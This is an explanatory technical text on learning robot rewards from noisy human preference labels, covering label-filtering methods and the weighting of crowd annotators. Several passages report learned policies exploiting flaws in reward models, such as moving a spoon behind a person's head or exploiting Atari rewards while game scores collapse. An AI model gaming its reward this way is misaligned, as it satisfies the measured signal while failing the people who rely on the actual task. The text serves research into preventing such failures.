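A reward model can score most clips correctly and still produce a bad policy, because training selects the behaviour with the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good ways to open a drawer, and the reward model's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors average out to about zero, but the highest score will typically be about 3.2 points too high, and training will select the behaviour that received it.

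Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can predict preferences accurately and still produce a robot that behaves poorly. They trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons each, all labelled correctly by a program. They then tested the models on new comparisons, and trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the reference rewards.

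| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the fault was in the reward rather than the learning algorithm. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The policy could therefore get a higher reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the model had almost no training examples.

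Those failures occurred even though every label was correct. Tien and colleagues repeated the test with simulated annotators based on *B-Pref*, including one that flipped 10% of its labels. The reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Two kinds of imperfect annotator produced reward models at least as accurate as those trained on perfect labels. One was Skip, which declines some questions but never answers wrongly.

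Rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the reference reward than those learned from perfect labels when compared on the behaviour in the training recordings, but further from it on the behaviour that the resulting policies produced. Testing a reward model on more comparisons like those it was trained on therefore gives little assurance about how a policy trained to maximise it will behave.

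### How errors feed back into the labels

Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policies, so no annotator had a chance to object to the spoon behind the head. In the usual learning loop, annotators do get that chance:

1. Wrong or missing labels give a poor behaviour too high a score.
2. The policy produces that behaviour more often.
3. More of the new clips therefore show it.
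4. Annotators judge those clips, and their labels either lower the score or confirm it.

To test whether labels need to keep arriving during training, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs on Atari games and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policies exploited loopholes in the learned reward, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. When labels kept arriving, the simulated annotator could mark down an exploit once it became common, and the team found no lasting exploitation. The game score still dropped temporarily at times while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

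The feedback loop corrects an error only if annotators recognise it. If they mistake the hand in front of the camera for a grasp, the policy will produce more fake grasps, and annotators will prefer them again in each new batch of labels. Even an annotator who recognises a fake grasp can do little when both clips show one, because a comparison only records which clip is better.

Scores that are too low may be harder to correct than scores that are too high. If early labels wrongly penalise touching a door handle, the policy will avoid touching it. Later clips will rarely show the robot doing so, and annotators will have little opportunity to raise the score for that action.

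Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human annotator's dislike of deaths produced a passive policy in a game that requires taking risks. Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that their annotators preferred clips in which the character seemed to explore in particular directions. This preference was meant to help, but it trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Such problems are one reason some researchers use crowd labels only to guide exploration, and not as the objective.

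### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers measure the combined effect of these problems by adding errors to a simulated annotator's labels and testing the resulting policy. In an early experiment from 2018, Ibarz and colleagues varied the rate of mislabelling in nine Atari games. Each policy learned from 6,800 labels and an expert's demonstrations. Error rates of 5 to 10%, the range they had observed in people, had little effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge.

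The small effect in most games is roughly what the label-cost formula would suggest. With 10% of labels flipped, 6,800 labels carry about as much information on close pairs as 4,350 clean ones, and the policies also learned from demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that in most comparisons neither clip earns any. Few labels therefore show what earns points, and errors among those few probably matter more. A robot learning to open a cabinet has the same problem early in training, when hardly any clips show progress.

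*B-Pref* supplied a broader test on robots in 2021. It compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two simulated walking tasks and two arm tasks. Each algorithm learned from each of the six standard annotators in turn, with ten runs per combination. The results depended mainly on whether the annotator gave wrong answers:

- **Oracle, Equal and Skip** do not reverse labels, and both algorithms did fairly well with them. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle, which has to pick a winner even when the clips are almost equally good.
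- **Mistake and Stoc** do reverse labels, and both algorithms often performed poorly with them, even though Mistake is wrong only 10% of the time.

The discussion of the results does not place Myopic in either group. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most cases, but wrong labels still made it perform worse. Softening the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, so that the reward model would fit them less closely, barely helped PEBBLE on the two-legged walking task when the labels came from the Mistake annotator.

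Skip worked well here but poorly in Tien and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the *B-Pref* policies kept producing new clips for the annotator to judge, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of recordings.

More recent methods can tolerate more errors, at least in simulation. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on a four-legged robot that had to walk, run, stand and jump. The method first learns a compact description of the robot's movements from unlabelled recordings. It then uses 2,000 labelled comparisons to find which direction in that description corresponds to the task, and to fine-tune the description. For this robot, the direction consists of 50 numbers, so there is much less to learn from the labels than when training a whole reward model from scratch.

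As the flip rate rose from 0 to 20%, average performance over the four tasks declined only gradually, and the method still outperformed all the competing methods. On a two-legged robot, performance held steady until the rate reached 20%. A related test suggests that the method tolerated flips because it had more labels than it needed. Cutting the number of labels for the four-legged robot from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%, though with a more limited set of recordings, and 2,000 labels with 20% flips are worth about 720 clean ones on close pairs.

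When Yang and colleagues raised the flip rate towards 50%, performance fell sharply for both their method and the older one they compared it with, and the gap between the two narrowed. This also fits the formula, by which 2,000 labels with 45% of them flipped are only as useful as 20 clean ones.

The recordings in this experiment were fixed, so a wrong label could not influence which clips were judged next. Li and colleagues ran a comparable test in which the robot kept producing new clips as it practised. When 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, their two-legged walker scored 848, 633, 363 and 120, even though the software filtered out labels it identified as wrong. The two experiments' learning algorithms differ too much to attribute the steeper decline to the feedback loop alone, but tolerance of errors in fixed recordings does not guarantee tolerance in a robot that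 is still learning.

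## Can a learner detect bad labels without knowing who gave them?

Software can catch many random errors because a reversed label tends to contradict what the reward model has learned from other labels. Systematic errors are harder to catch because they are consistent with one another. The reward model may learn them, and the software may then reject correct labels. Most of the evidence comes from simulated annotators, and the main test with inexperienced people involved only five students.

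### A fixed allowance for error

The simplest method makes no attempt to find particular bad labels. It builds one error rate into the loss for all of them, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the clip the annotator chose. The ordinary loss for that label is $-\ln P$. With the allowance for random answers, it becomes

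$$-\ln(0.05 + 0.9P).$$

As $P$ approaches 0, the ordinary loss grows without limit, while the second formula never exceeds $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the scores during training. This slope is how much the loss falls for each point that the chosen clip gains on the other. It is $1-P$ for the ordinary loss and $0.9P(1-P)/(0.05+0.9P)$ with the allowance.

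| Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Ordinary loss | Loss with allowance | Ordinary pull | Pull with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Under the ordinary loss, the labels with the lowest predicted probability have the most influence, and these include slips on easy comparisons. With the allowance, such labels have almost no influence. The method is crude, though, because someone has to choose the rate in advance and the same rate applies to easy and hard comparisons. It also reduces the influence of a correct label if the reward model has learned to assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

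### How RIME filters labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, went further and tested each label separately. Their method, an extension of PEBBLE, relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that still has a high loss after some training is therefore more likely to be wrong. Each time new labels arrive, RIME does the following:

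1. It measures the conflict between every label and the reward model's prediction. When a label names a winner, the conflict equals the ordinary loss, $-\ln P$.
2. It keeps labels whose conflict is below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses labels whose conflict is above 6.9, which means that the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is below 0.1%.
4. It drops the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest.

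The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose every correct label has a conflict of at most ρ. The better clip in each comparison then has a predicted probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and the worse clip at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A reversed label must therefore have a conflict of at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If ρ is 0.1, the predicted probability for the better clip is always at least 90%, and every reversed label has a conflict of at least 2.35. A threshold can then easily separate reversed labels from correct ones. If ρ exceeds 0.69, some correct labels may have predicted probabilities below 50%, and the conflict values of the two groups can overlap.

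Since nobody knows which labels are correct, RIME sets ρ to the highest conflict among the labels it last trained on. It also raises the threshold by one to three standard deviations of the conflicts, with the largest increase at the start. The higher threshold protects correct labels about new behaviour, which may conflict with the prediction only because the reward model has not seen anything similar.

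With 30% of labels reversed, the threshold settled at 0.97 (a predicted probability of 38%) for a walking robot and 0.71 (49%) for an arm that presses a button. By the end, the arm was learning almost entirely from labels that matched its reward model's existing predictions.

A filter of this kind needs a reasonable reward model from the beginning, so RIME uses a *warm start*. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, RIME also trains the reward model to predict the reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward model then starts with some information about the robot's states, and the change is less abrupt for the policy when the first labels arrive.

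### How well RIME works

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks, with labels flipped at five rates up to 30%. The walking robot's score, averaged over those rates, was 692 with PEBBLE and 838 with RIME. A four-legged robot's average score rose from 209 to 416, and the arm's average success at pressing the button rose from 50% to 86%. RIME did not improve the average score on a running task, which was 602 with RIME and 605 with PEBBLE.

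With 30% of labels flipped, the thresholds alone raised success on the button task from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80%. The walking robot had only 1,000 labels, compared with 20,000 for the arm, and depended more on the warm start. The thresholds alone raised its score from 431 to 457, and the complete method raised it to 741.

A simpler rule, which drops the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of the total, came close to RIME on some tasks. On the four-legged robot, it scored 295 and RIME scored 301. But the 30% limit happened to equal the rate at which labels were flipped, which a project with a real crowd would not know.

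Softening the labels to 0.95 and 0.05 barely helped, as in *B-Pref*. Softening closely resembles Christiano and colleagues' allowance, but it changes the label instead of the prediction. A label's pull becomes $0.95-P$, so a label that contradicts a confident prediction still pulls almost as hard as before.

RIME failed on the running task at a flip rate of 40% and on the walking task at 45%, and more labels helped little. At 40%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised the walking robot's score only from 498 to 555. By the label-cost formula, those 10,000 labels were worth about 400 clean ones on close pairs. At a flip rate of 10%, RIME scored 909 with 500 labels, which were worth only about 320 clean ones. So a lack of information cannot fully explain the low scores at 40%. When so many labels are wrong, the early predictions are often wrong too, and the filter may discard the labels that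 would have corrected them.

 

Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students from unrelated subjects and told them only that Hopper, the one-legged robot, should do backflips. Each robot learned from one student's 100 labels, and the students did not know whether a clip came from RIME or PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted an expert's hand-coded reward, yet RIME produced repeated backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

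If those contradictions had been random flips, 100 labels on close pairs would have given about as much information as four clean ones. Four comparisons are hardly enough to teach a backflip, so many of the contradictions probably came from close calls or differences of opinion.

### Other ways to limit the damage

R3M keeps every label but gives each one its own error term. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, start from the score gap $d$, which is positive if the annotator's choice has the higher score and negative otherwise. They add a correction δ and minimise

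$$-\ln\sigma(d+\delta) + \lambda\delta, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A larger δ makes the label more probable, but each point of δ costs λ, so δ should be zero for most labels. The best value is

$$\delta = \max\!\left(\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - d,\; 0\right).$$

With λ = 0.1, the logarithm is 2.2. A label needs no correction if the clip marked as better leads by 3 points. If that clip trails by 3 points, the label gets a δ of 5.2, which raises its probability to 90% and cuts its influence on the scores from 0.95 to 0.1. No label's influence can exceed 0.1, so a label that strongly contradicts the scores has no more effect than one comparing clips with nearly equal scores.

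Bukharin and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that R3M can learn the reward as accurately as it would from clean labels if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. A crowd with a constant error rate does not meet this condition.

In tests on three simulated robots, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and error rate. But when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on the clearest comparisons, it reached only 16 to 26% of the score attainable with the reference reward. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings using scores under the reference reward, which would not be available in a real project.

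In RIME, a single reward model selects its own training labels, so it may reinforce its early mistakes. TREND (Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training three reward models, each of which selects apparently clean labels for the others. Li and colleagues describe TREND as robust when up to 40% of labels are flipped, but it needs demonstrations, so someone has to be able to perform the task.

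Mixing Corrupted Preferences (MCP) blends labelled comparisons into new ones. If a blend combines a wrong label with a correct one, the resulting label is only partly wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that their method, which tracks who gave each label, outperformed both MCP and RIME when some annotators consistently reversed their answers.

Kang and colleagues' STRAPPER was designed for cases where human labels are scarce. One reward model learns from the human labels and then labels comparisons that nobody has judged. A second model learns from both sets of labels and replaces the first, and the cycle repeats. Such systems often use *consistency regularisation*, which encourages a model to make the same prediction for a clip and a slightly altered copy. This can go wrong when a small change is fatal, as when a car fails to avoid a pedestrian.

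Kang and colleagues therefore added *peer regularisation*. It takes the prediction $P_1$ for one comparison, its label $y_1$ and the label $y_2$ from an unrelated comparison, and subtracts one loss from the other:

$$\ell(P_1,y_1)-\ell(P_1,y_2).$$

A reward model that gives the same answer to every comparison gains nothing from this, because it fits the unrelated label as well as the real one. The subtraction also counteracts random flips. With a flip rate of ε, the average of either loss becomes

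$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(P_1,y)+\varepsilon\,[\ell(P_1,A)+\ell(P_1,B)].$$

The bracket is the same in both losses, so it cancels and leaves the clean result multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which has its minimum in the same place. The bracket doesn't cancel if some comparisons have higher flip rates than others. Kang and colleagues report that STRAPPER consistently outperformed earlier methods on movement and manipulation tasks.

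SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, puts all the chosen clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, ignoring which clip beat which. It then trains a network to produce a numerical summary of each set. Behaviour gets a higher reward the more it resembles the summary of the chosen clips. One mislabelled clip among hundreds has little effect on that summary.

For one set of hopping recordings, researchers added random flips to human labels at rates of 0, 10, 20 and 40%. SARA scored 85, 84, 83 and 66, while Kim and colleagues' reward model scored 74, 86, 50 and 59. SARA outscored that model in 16 of 24 combinations of task and added flip rate. However, SARA loses detail because a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one counts as a chosen clip, just as an excellent one does.

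All these methods depend on correct labels outweighing wrong ones among similar clips. RIME, R3M and TREND rely on this most directly, by treating a label as suspect if it conflicts with a confident prediction. The prediction in effect replaces a majority vote when only one person has judged a comparison.

### When errors follow a pattern

Li and colleagues tested this assumption in January 2026 with feature-dependent noise, in which errors are more likely on some clips than on others. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which has a filter. SURF uses the reward model to label extra clips, and RUNE encourages exploration where the reward model is uncertain. They used three robot movement tasks and three arm tasks, and reversed 10 to 40% of the labels. The table gives average final scores for the movement tasks with 30% of labels reversed, with RIME first and PEBBLE second.

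| Type of error | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| Similar clips | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| Differences in torque | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| Small predicted gaps | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |
| Similar clips and small gaps | 369 / 391 | 295 / 514 | 156 / 154 |

RIME scored lower with patterned errors than with random ones in 58 of 84 cases, which covered seven kinds of patterned error and all the flip rates. PEBBLE, which has no filter, beat RIME in 30 of the 84. At least one of the three unfiltered methods beat RIME in 45, but that count favors the unfiltered methods because it includes every case where any one of them scored higher.

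The results depend heavily on the task. PEBBLE beat RIME in 18 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, where Cheng and colleagues had also found no advantage for RIME, but in only 8 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. On the arm tasks, PEBBLE beat RIME in 9 of 48 cases. Li and colleagues write that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, but the final scores in their tables give 86%, 46% and 29%.

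Small differences also deserve little weight, since each score averages only five runs. With 30% of 1,000 labels flipped at random, RIME scored 363 on Walker in these tests but 741 in Cheng and colleagues' own tests.

### How a filter can reject correct labels

A jerky arm puts a plate in the right place, and a smooth arm misses. If 70 of 100 labels comparing the two wrongly favour the smooth arm, a reward model trained on all of them will predict that choice with a probability of about 70%. The wrong labels then have a conflict of 0.36 and the correct ones 1.20. With a threshold of 0.97, RIME keeps the 70 wrong labels and drops the 30 correct ones.

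In the next round, the reward model learns only from the wrong labels, and its prediction becomes more certain. Once the prediction passes 99.9%, RIME reverses the correct labels as well. PEBBLE would also prefer the smooth arm, but its score gap would stay near 0.85, while RIME's could grow beyond 6.9. Labels on other comparisons are more likely to outweigh PEBBLE's smaller gap. If only 30 of the 100 labels were wrong, the same process would remove the errors, which is why the filter works well with random flips.

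Wrong labels can also get past the filter when two clips have similar predicted scores. If the scores are 4.1 and 4.0, a label that marks the second clip as better has a conflict of only 0.74, which is below the 0.97 threshold, so RIME keeps it.

This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not measure how many correct labels RIME rejected. They treated low scores as a sign that errors were hard to detect, but one of their experiments casts doubt on that. They flipped the labels whose wrong versions conflicted least with RIME's predictions, so that the errors would escape the filter. On Walker, RIME scored higher with these errors than with random ones at every flip rate. On Quadruped, with 30% of labels flipped, it scored 85 with these errors and 313 with random ones. Errors that escape detection may therefore do little harm on one task but a lot on another.

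### Language models as annotators

Li and colleagues also tried two larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that labelled the cart task, and added a second task in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained on labels with the same share of random errors.

| Model size | Cart: error rate | Cart: score with model / random errors | Football: error rate | Football: score with model / random errors |
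|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46% | −201 / −2,237 | 46% | 5 / 67 |
| 32 billion | 7% | −158 / −22 | 36% | 301 / 362 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 / −23 | 30% | 85 / 3 |

Random errors gave better scores than language models' errors in four of the six comparisons, despite the smallest model's result on the cart task. The larger models had only one run each, and no policy solved the football task, so the table does not show that language models' errors are generally less harmful.

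On the football task too, many of the models' mistakes involved nearly identical images, so Li and colleagues liken them to similarity noise. In one football image, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### Using knowledge of the errors

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models instead of one and combines their scores differently for different clips, so it doesn't have to average incompatible labels. The paper reports that this predicts preferences better and produces more reliable policies than strong single-model methods.

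Li and colleagues tried a more direct remedy for errors on similar clips. When they knew the error rate, they removed that share of the labels, starting with the most similar pairs, and this consistently outperformed RIME on Walker. When they didn't know the rate, they trained on only the least similar half of the pairs, which still helped when 30 or 40% of labels were wrong. Both versions require knowing what kind of mistake annotators make, which they acknowledge is a strict assumption.

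## Can a learner work out which annotators to trust?

A label that conflicts with the reward model may come from a careful person who slipped once or from someone who guesses every time. Software that records who gave each label can tell these people apart, because a careless person's errors add up over many comparisons. It can then give reliable annotators more weight, and even reverse the answers of anyone who consistently picks the worse clip. This works well in simulation, as long as reliable annotators outnumber those who are consistently wrong and people don't all make the same mistakes. The robot experiments have so far used only simulated annotators.

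### Weighted votes

When several people answer the same comparison, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this assumes everyone is equally reliable and that people err independently.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge clips of a robot closing a drawer. Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority can be right in three ways:

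- Ana, Ben and Chloe are all right: 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34.2%.
- Ana and exactly one of the others are right: 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 45.6%.
- Ana is wrong but Ben and Chloe are right: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8%.

These add up to 81.6%, so the majority vote is much less accurate than Ana alone.

A weighted vote avoids this loss. If an annotator is right with probability $p$, the best weight is the log-odds

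$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This gives Ana a weight of 2.94 and the others 0.41 each. Ben and Chloe together have only 0.81, so Ana's answer always wins and the vote is right 95% of the time. Outvoting her would take eight people as accurate as Ben. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for clip A counts as evidence for clip B.

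### Estimating answers and error rates together

These weights depend on the annotators' error rates, which nobody knows. The error rates would be easy to calculate if the correct answers were known, but a weighted vote needs the error rates to estimate those answers well. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the error rates and the correct answers together.

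Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability of each response for each correct answer. For a comparison, it includes the probability that the annotator picks the left clip when the left one is better, and the probability that they pick it when the right one is better. The matrix can therefore describe someone who tends to click on the left. The model also assumes that, given the correct answer, one person's response doesn't help predict another's.

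The estimation goes in a loop:

1. Take the majority votes as provisional answers.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that person's error rates.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the estimates settle.

In the drawer example, Ana agrees with the majority 83% of the time, and Ben and Chloe each agree with it 76% of the time. Judging them by the majority vote therefore makes Ana look less accurate than she is and the other two look more accurate. When Ana disagrees with both of them, the first pass estimates only a 33% chance that she is right. Later passes raise the estimate to 43%, 47%, 50% and 52%, and with enough comparisons it eventually reaches the true figure of 89%.

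This works only if the loop keeps the probabilities. If it rounded each one to a definite answer after the first pass, it would return to the majority votes and make no further progress.

Each pass fits the labels at least as well as the previous one, but the loop can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) note in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that starting from majority votes can lead to such poor solutions. They developed another way to estimate reliability, which can also provide a better starting point.

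### What agreement reveals

The Spectral Meta-Learner uses how often each pair of annotators agrees. Each answer is +1 for the left clip or −1 for the right. If the left clip is better in half of the comparisons, and each annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on which clip is better, the covariance between two annotators' answers is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

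Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 59% of the time. They disagree the other 41%, so their covariance is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. Ana and Chloe's covariance is also 0.18. Ben and Chloe agree only 52% of the time, so theirs is 0.04. All these numbers can be calculated from the labels without knowing any of the correct answers.

For annotators $i$ and $j$ with independent errors, Parisi and colleagues proved that the covariance is

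$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1-b^2).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is annotator $i$'s *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy when the left clip is better and their accuracy when the right clip is better. The imbalance $b$ is the share of comparisons in which the left clip is better minus the share in which the right clip is better, which is zero in this example.

Ana's covariance with Ben contains her factor and his, and her covariance with Chloe contains her factor and Chloe's. Multiplying the two covariances and dividing by the one between Ben and Chloe leaves Ana's factor squared. So

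$$2\pi_{\text{Ana}} - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{0.04}} = 0.9,$$

which gives $\pi_{\text{Ana}} = 0.95$, her true accuracy. The same calculation for Ben gives 0.2, or 60%.

With a larger crowd, the software finds one number per annotator so that the pairwise products of these numbers come as close as possible to the covariances. The numbers form the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the covariances. The Spectral Meta-Learner uses them to weight the annotators' votes.

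The square root could equally be −0.9, which would make Ben's and Chloe's values −0.2 each. The products would stay the same, but Ana would be right only 5% of the time and the others 40%. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, so the method has to assume, for example, that most people do better than guessing.

The weights also only approximate the log-odds. Five people like Ben, with weights of 0.2 each, can outvote Ana, whose weight is 0.9, although by the log-odds it should take eight. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fall short when one member is much better than all the others.

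The estimates can also be rough. With 100 comparisons, each covariance has a standard error of about 0.1, while the covariance between Ben and Chloe is only 0.04. With three annotators, it would take thousands of comparisons to get close to the exact figures above. A larger crowd helps because it contains many more pairs of annotators, so some of the noise averages out.

### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues applied the Spectral Meta-Learner to preference-based reinforcement learning. At regular intervals, their system sends a batch of comparisons to the whole crowd, estimates a weight for each annotator and combines the votes on each comparison into a single label. The reward model learns from these labels as if they came from one person.

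They first compared the labels themselves, using a simulated walking robot and 100 randomly generated crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 annotators). In about 90% of the crowds, the weighted labels had fewer errors than majority votes. The gain was mostly under 4 percentage points and tended to be larger in crowds whose members differed more in reliability. In nearly every crowd, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best individual's labels.

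Those annotators followed the *B-Pref* design, so they all tended to make mistakes on close comparisons. Their errors were not fully independent, but the method still improved the labels.

Chhan and colleagues then trained policies on three simulated movement tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. They picked one crowd where weighting cut the label error by about 4 points and another where it made little difference. Weighted labels from the first crowd gave better policies than majority votes on all three tasks, and on two of them the policies came close to those trained on perfect labels. The advantage was much smaller with the second crowd.

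This is a bigger effect than a 4-point gain might suggest. Chhan and colleagues believe the benefit compounds, because a slightly better reward model early on leads to a better policy, which supplies the next clips. They did not test this explanation separately. The results average only six runs per method, after they dropped the two best and two worst of ten.

The main practical drawback is that every annotator had to answer every comparison, so a crowd of 15 gave 15 labels per comparison, where most systems collect one. The same effort could have covered 15 times as many comparisons with one label each, which may or may not have been a better use of the labelling budget. The weights can also reveal a minority of annotators with a different aim, which matters when disagreement isn't simply error.

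### Copied answers and shared mistakes

The method is vulnerable to annotators who make the same mistakes. Suppose Chloe simply copies Ben. They now agree on everything, so their covariance is 1 instead of 0.04. The estimate for Ana becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{1}} = 0.18,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 59%. The estimate for Ben and Chloe becomes 1, or 100%. The software has mistaken their agreement for accuracy and will now follow them instead of Ana.

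This can happen even when annotators don't copy each other. If a hand in front of the camera looks like a grasp to most of them, they will agree with one another, and someone who correctly sees that it isn't a grasp will look unreliable. A majority vote would also give the wrong label, but the weighted vote may then discount that person's answers to other comparisons.

Parisi and colleagues analysed a deliberate version of the problem, in which the members of a "cartel" all answer according to a target of their own. Given enough answers, the Spectral Meta-Learner gives the cartel almost no weight, provided that its target is unrelated to the truth and the pattern of agreement among honest members is stronger. In a simulation where the cartel made up 20% of the whole group, the method's answers were nearly perfect, while majority voting did much worse. Every method failed once the cartel grew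 too large.

They also tested the method on the predictions of 33 machine-learning programs for 17 real datasets. On some datasets many of the programs made identical errors, so the independence assumption clearly failed. Even so, the median accuracy of a Dawid–Skene loop was at least as high when it started from the spectral weights as when it started from majority votes. But people watching robots may share different kinds of mistakes than these programs did.

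### Annotators who answer only a few questions

In a real crowd, most people answer only some of the questions. If 100 people each answer 20 comparisons chosen at random from a pool of 500, any two of them will have 0.8 comparisons in common on average, which is far too few to estimate how often they agree.

The reward model can help check a person's labels on clips that nobody else has judged. For example, if many people's labels show that an upright gait is better than a stumbling one, the software can check a newcomer's labels on other clips of stumbling. *Crowd-BT*, a model from 2013, uses the formula for random flips but gives each person a separate flip rate. Training estimates the scores and flip rates together.

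Researchers still build on this idea outside robotics. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates scores for items along with the reliability of the workers who compare them. For language models, *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loop much like Dawid and Skene's, which estimates how likely each label is to be correct and weights it accordingly in training.

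Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, extended Crowd-BT to neural reward models. Their version, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates the reliability of each label instead of each person. A small neural network makes the estimate from three kinds of information:

- who gave the label;
- what other people answered to the same comparison, and who they were;
- which clip the reward model currently favours, and by how much.

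Suppose a trusted annotator says that clip B is better, while two others answer "A is better" and "equally good". Both disagree with the trusted annotator, but the tie is probably closer to the truth, and the network can learn to rate it as more reliable. It can also learn that a tie is less reliable when the reward model gives the two clips very different scores. Training starts by treating almost every label as correct, so that the reward model has labels to learn from, and then alternates between improving the scores and improving the reliability estimates.

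Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on recordings from four Atari games, with 2,500 simulated annotators who each judged at most 20 comparisons. The annotators were right 70% of the time on average, and up to ten of them judged each comparison. In Seaquest and Enduro, Deep Crowd-BT produced better policies than both majority voting and a reward model that treated every label as correct. In Breakout and Beam Rider, majority voting led to final scores similar to Deep Crowd-BT's, but learning was slower.

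It is less clear that the extra information helped. In Breakout, a version that used only the annotator's identity, which amounts to Crowd-BT, did slightly better than the full method, perhaps because a simpler model overfits less. In Seaquest, leaving out the reward model's prediction made the policy much worse. Each result is an average of three runs. The recordings were fixed, so the experiment did not test how errors in the reward affect the clips people judge later.

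### Trust, ignore or reverse

*TriTrust-PBRL*, the method that Hosseini and colleagues published in 2026, works while the robot is still learning and doesn't need two people to judge the same comparison. It adds one number to the reward model for each annotator, the trust parameter $\alpha_k$. The chance that annotator $k$ prefers clip A is

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B).$$

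Suppose clip A scores 2 points higher than clip B. With a trust of 1, the annotator chooses A 88% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With a trust of 0, the annotator chooses A 50% of the time. With a trust of −1, the annotator chooses A 12% of the time, so a label for B is evidence that A is better.

A person who misread the instructions or mixed up the two answer keys could end up with negative trust. Their labels would mislead an ordinary reward model, and a filter would at best discard them. TriTrust-PBRL can use them, because reliably wrong answers, once reversed, are as informative as reliably correct ones.

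Training adjusts trust with the same kind of small steps that it uses for the reward model. The slope of the loss with respect to an annotator's trust is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \left[P_k(A \succ B) - y\right]\Delta,$$

where the sum runs over that person's comparisons and $y$ is 1 for a label for A and 0 for a label for B. A negative slope means that raising trust would reduce the loss.

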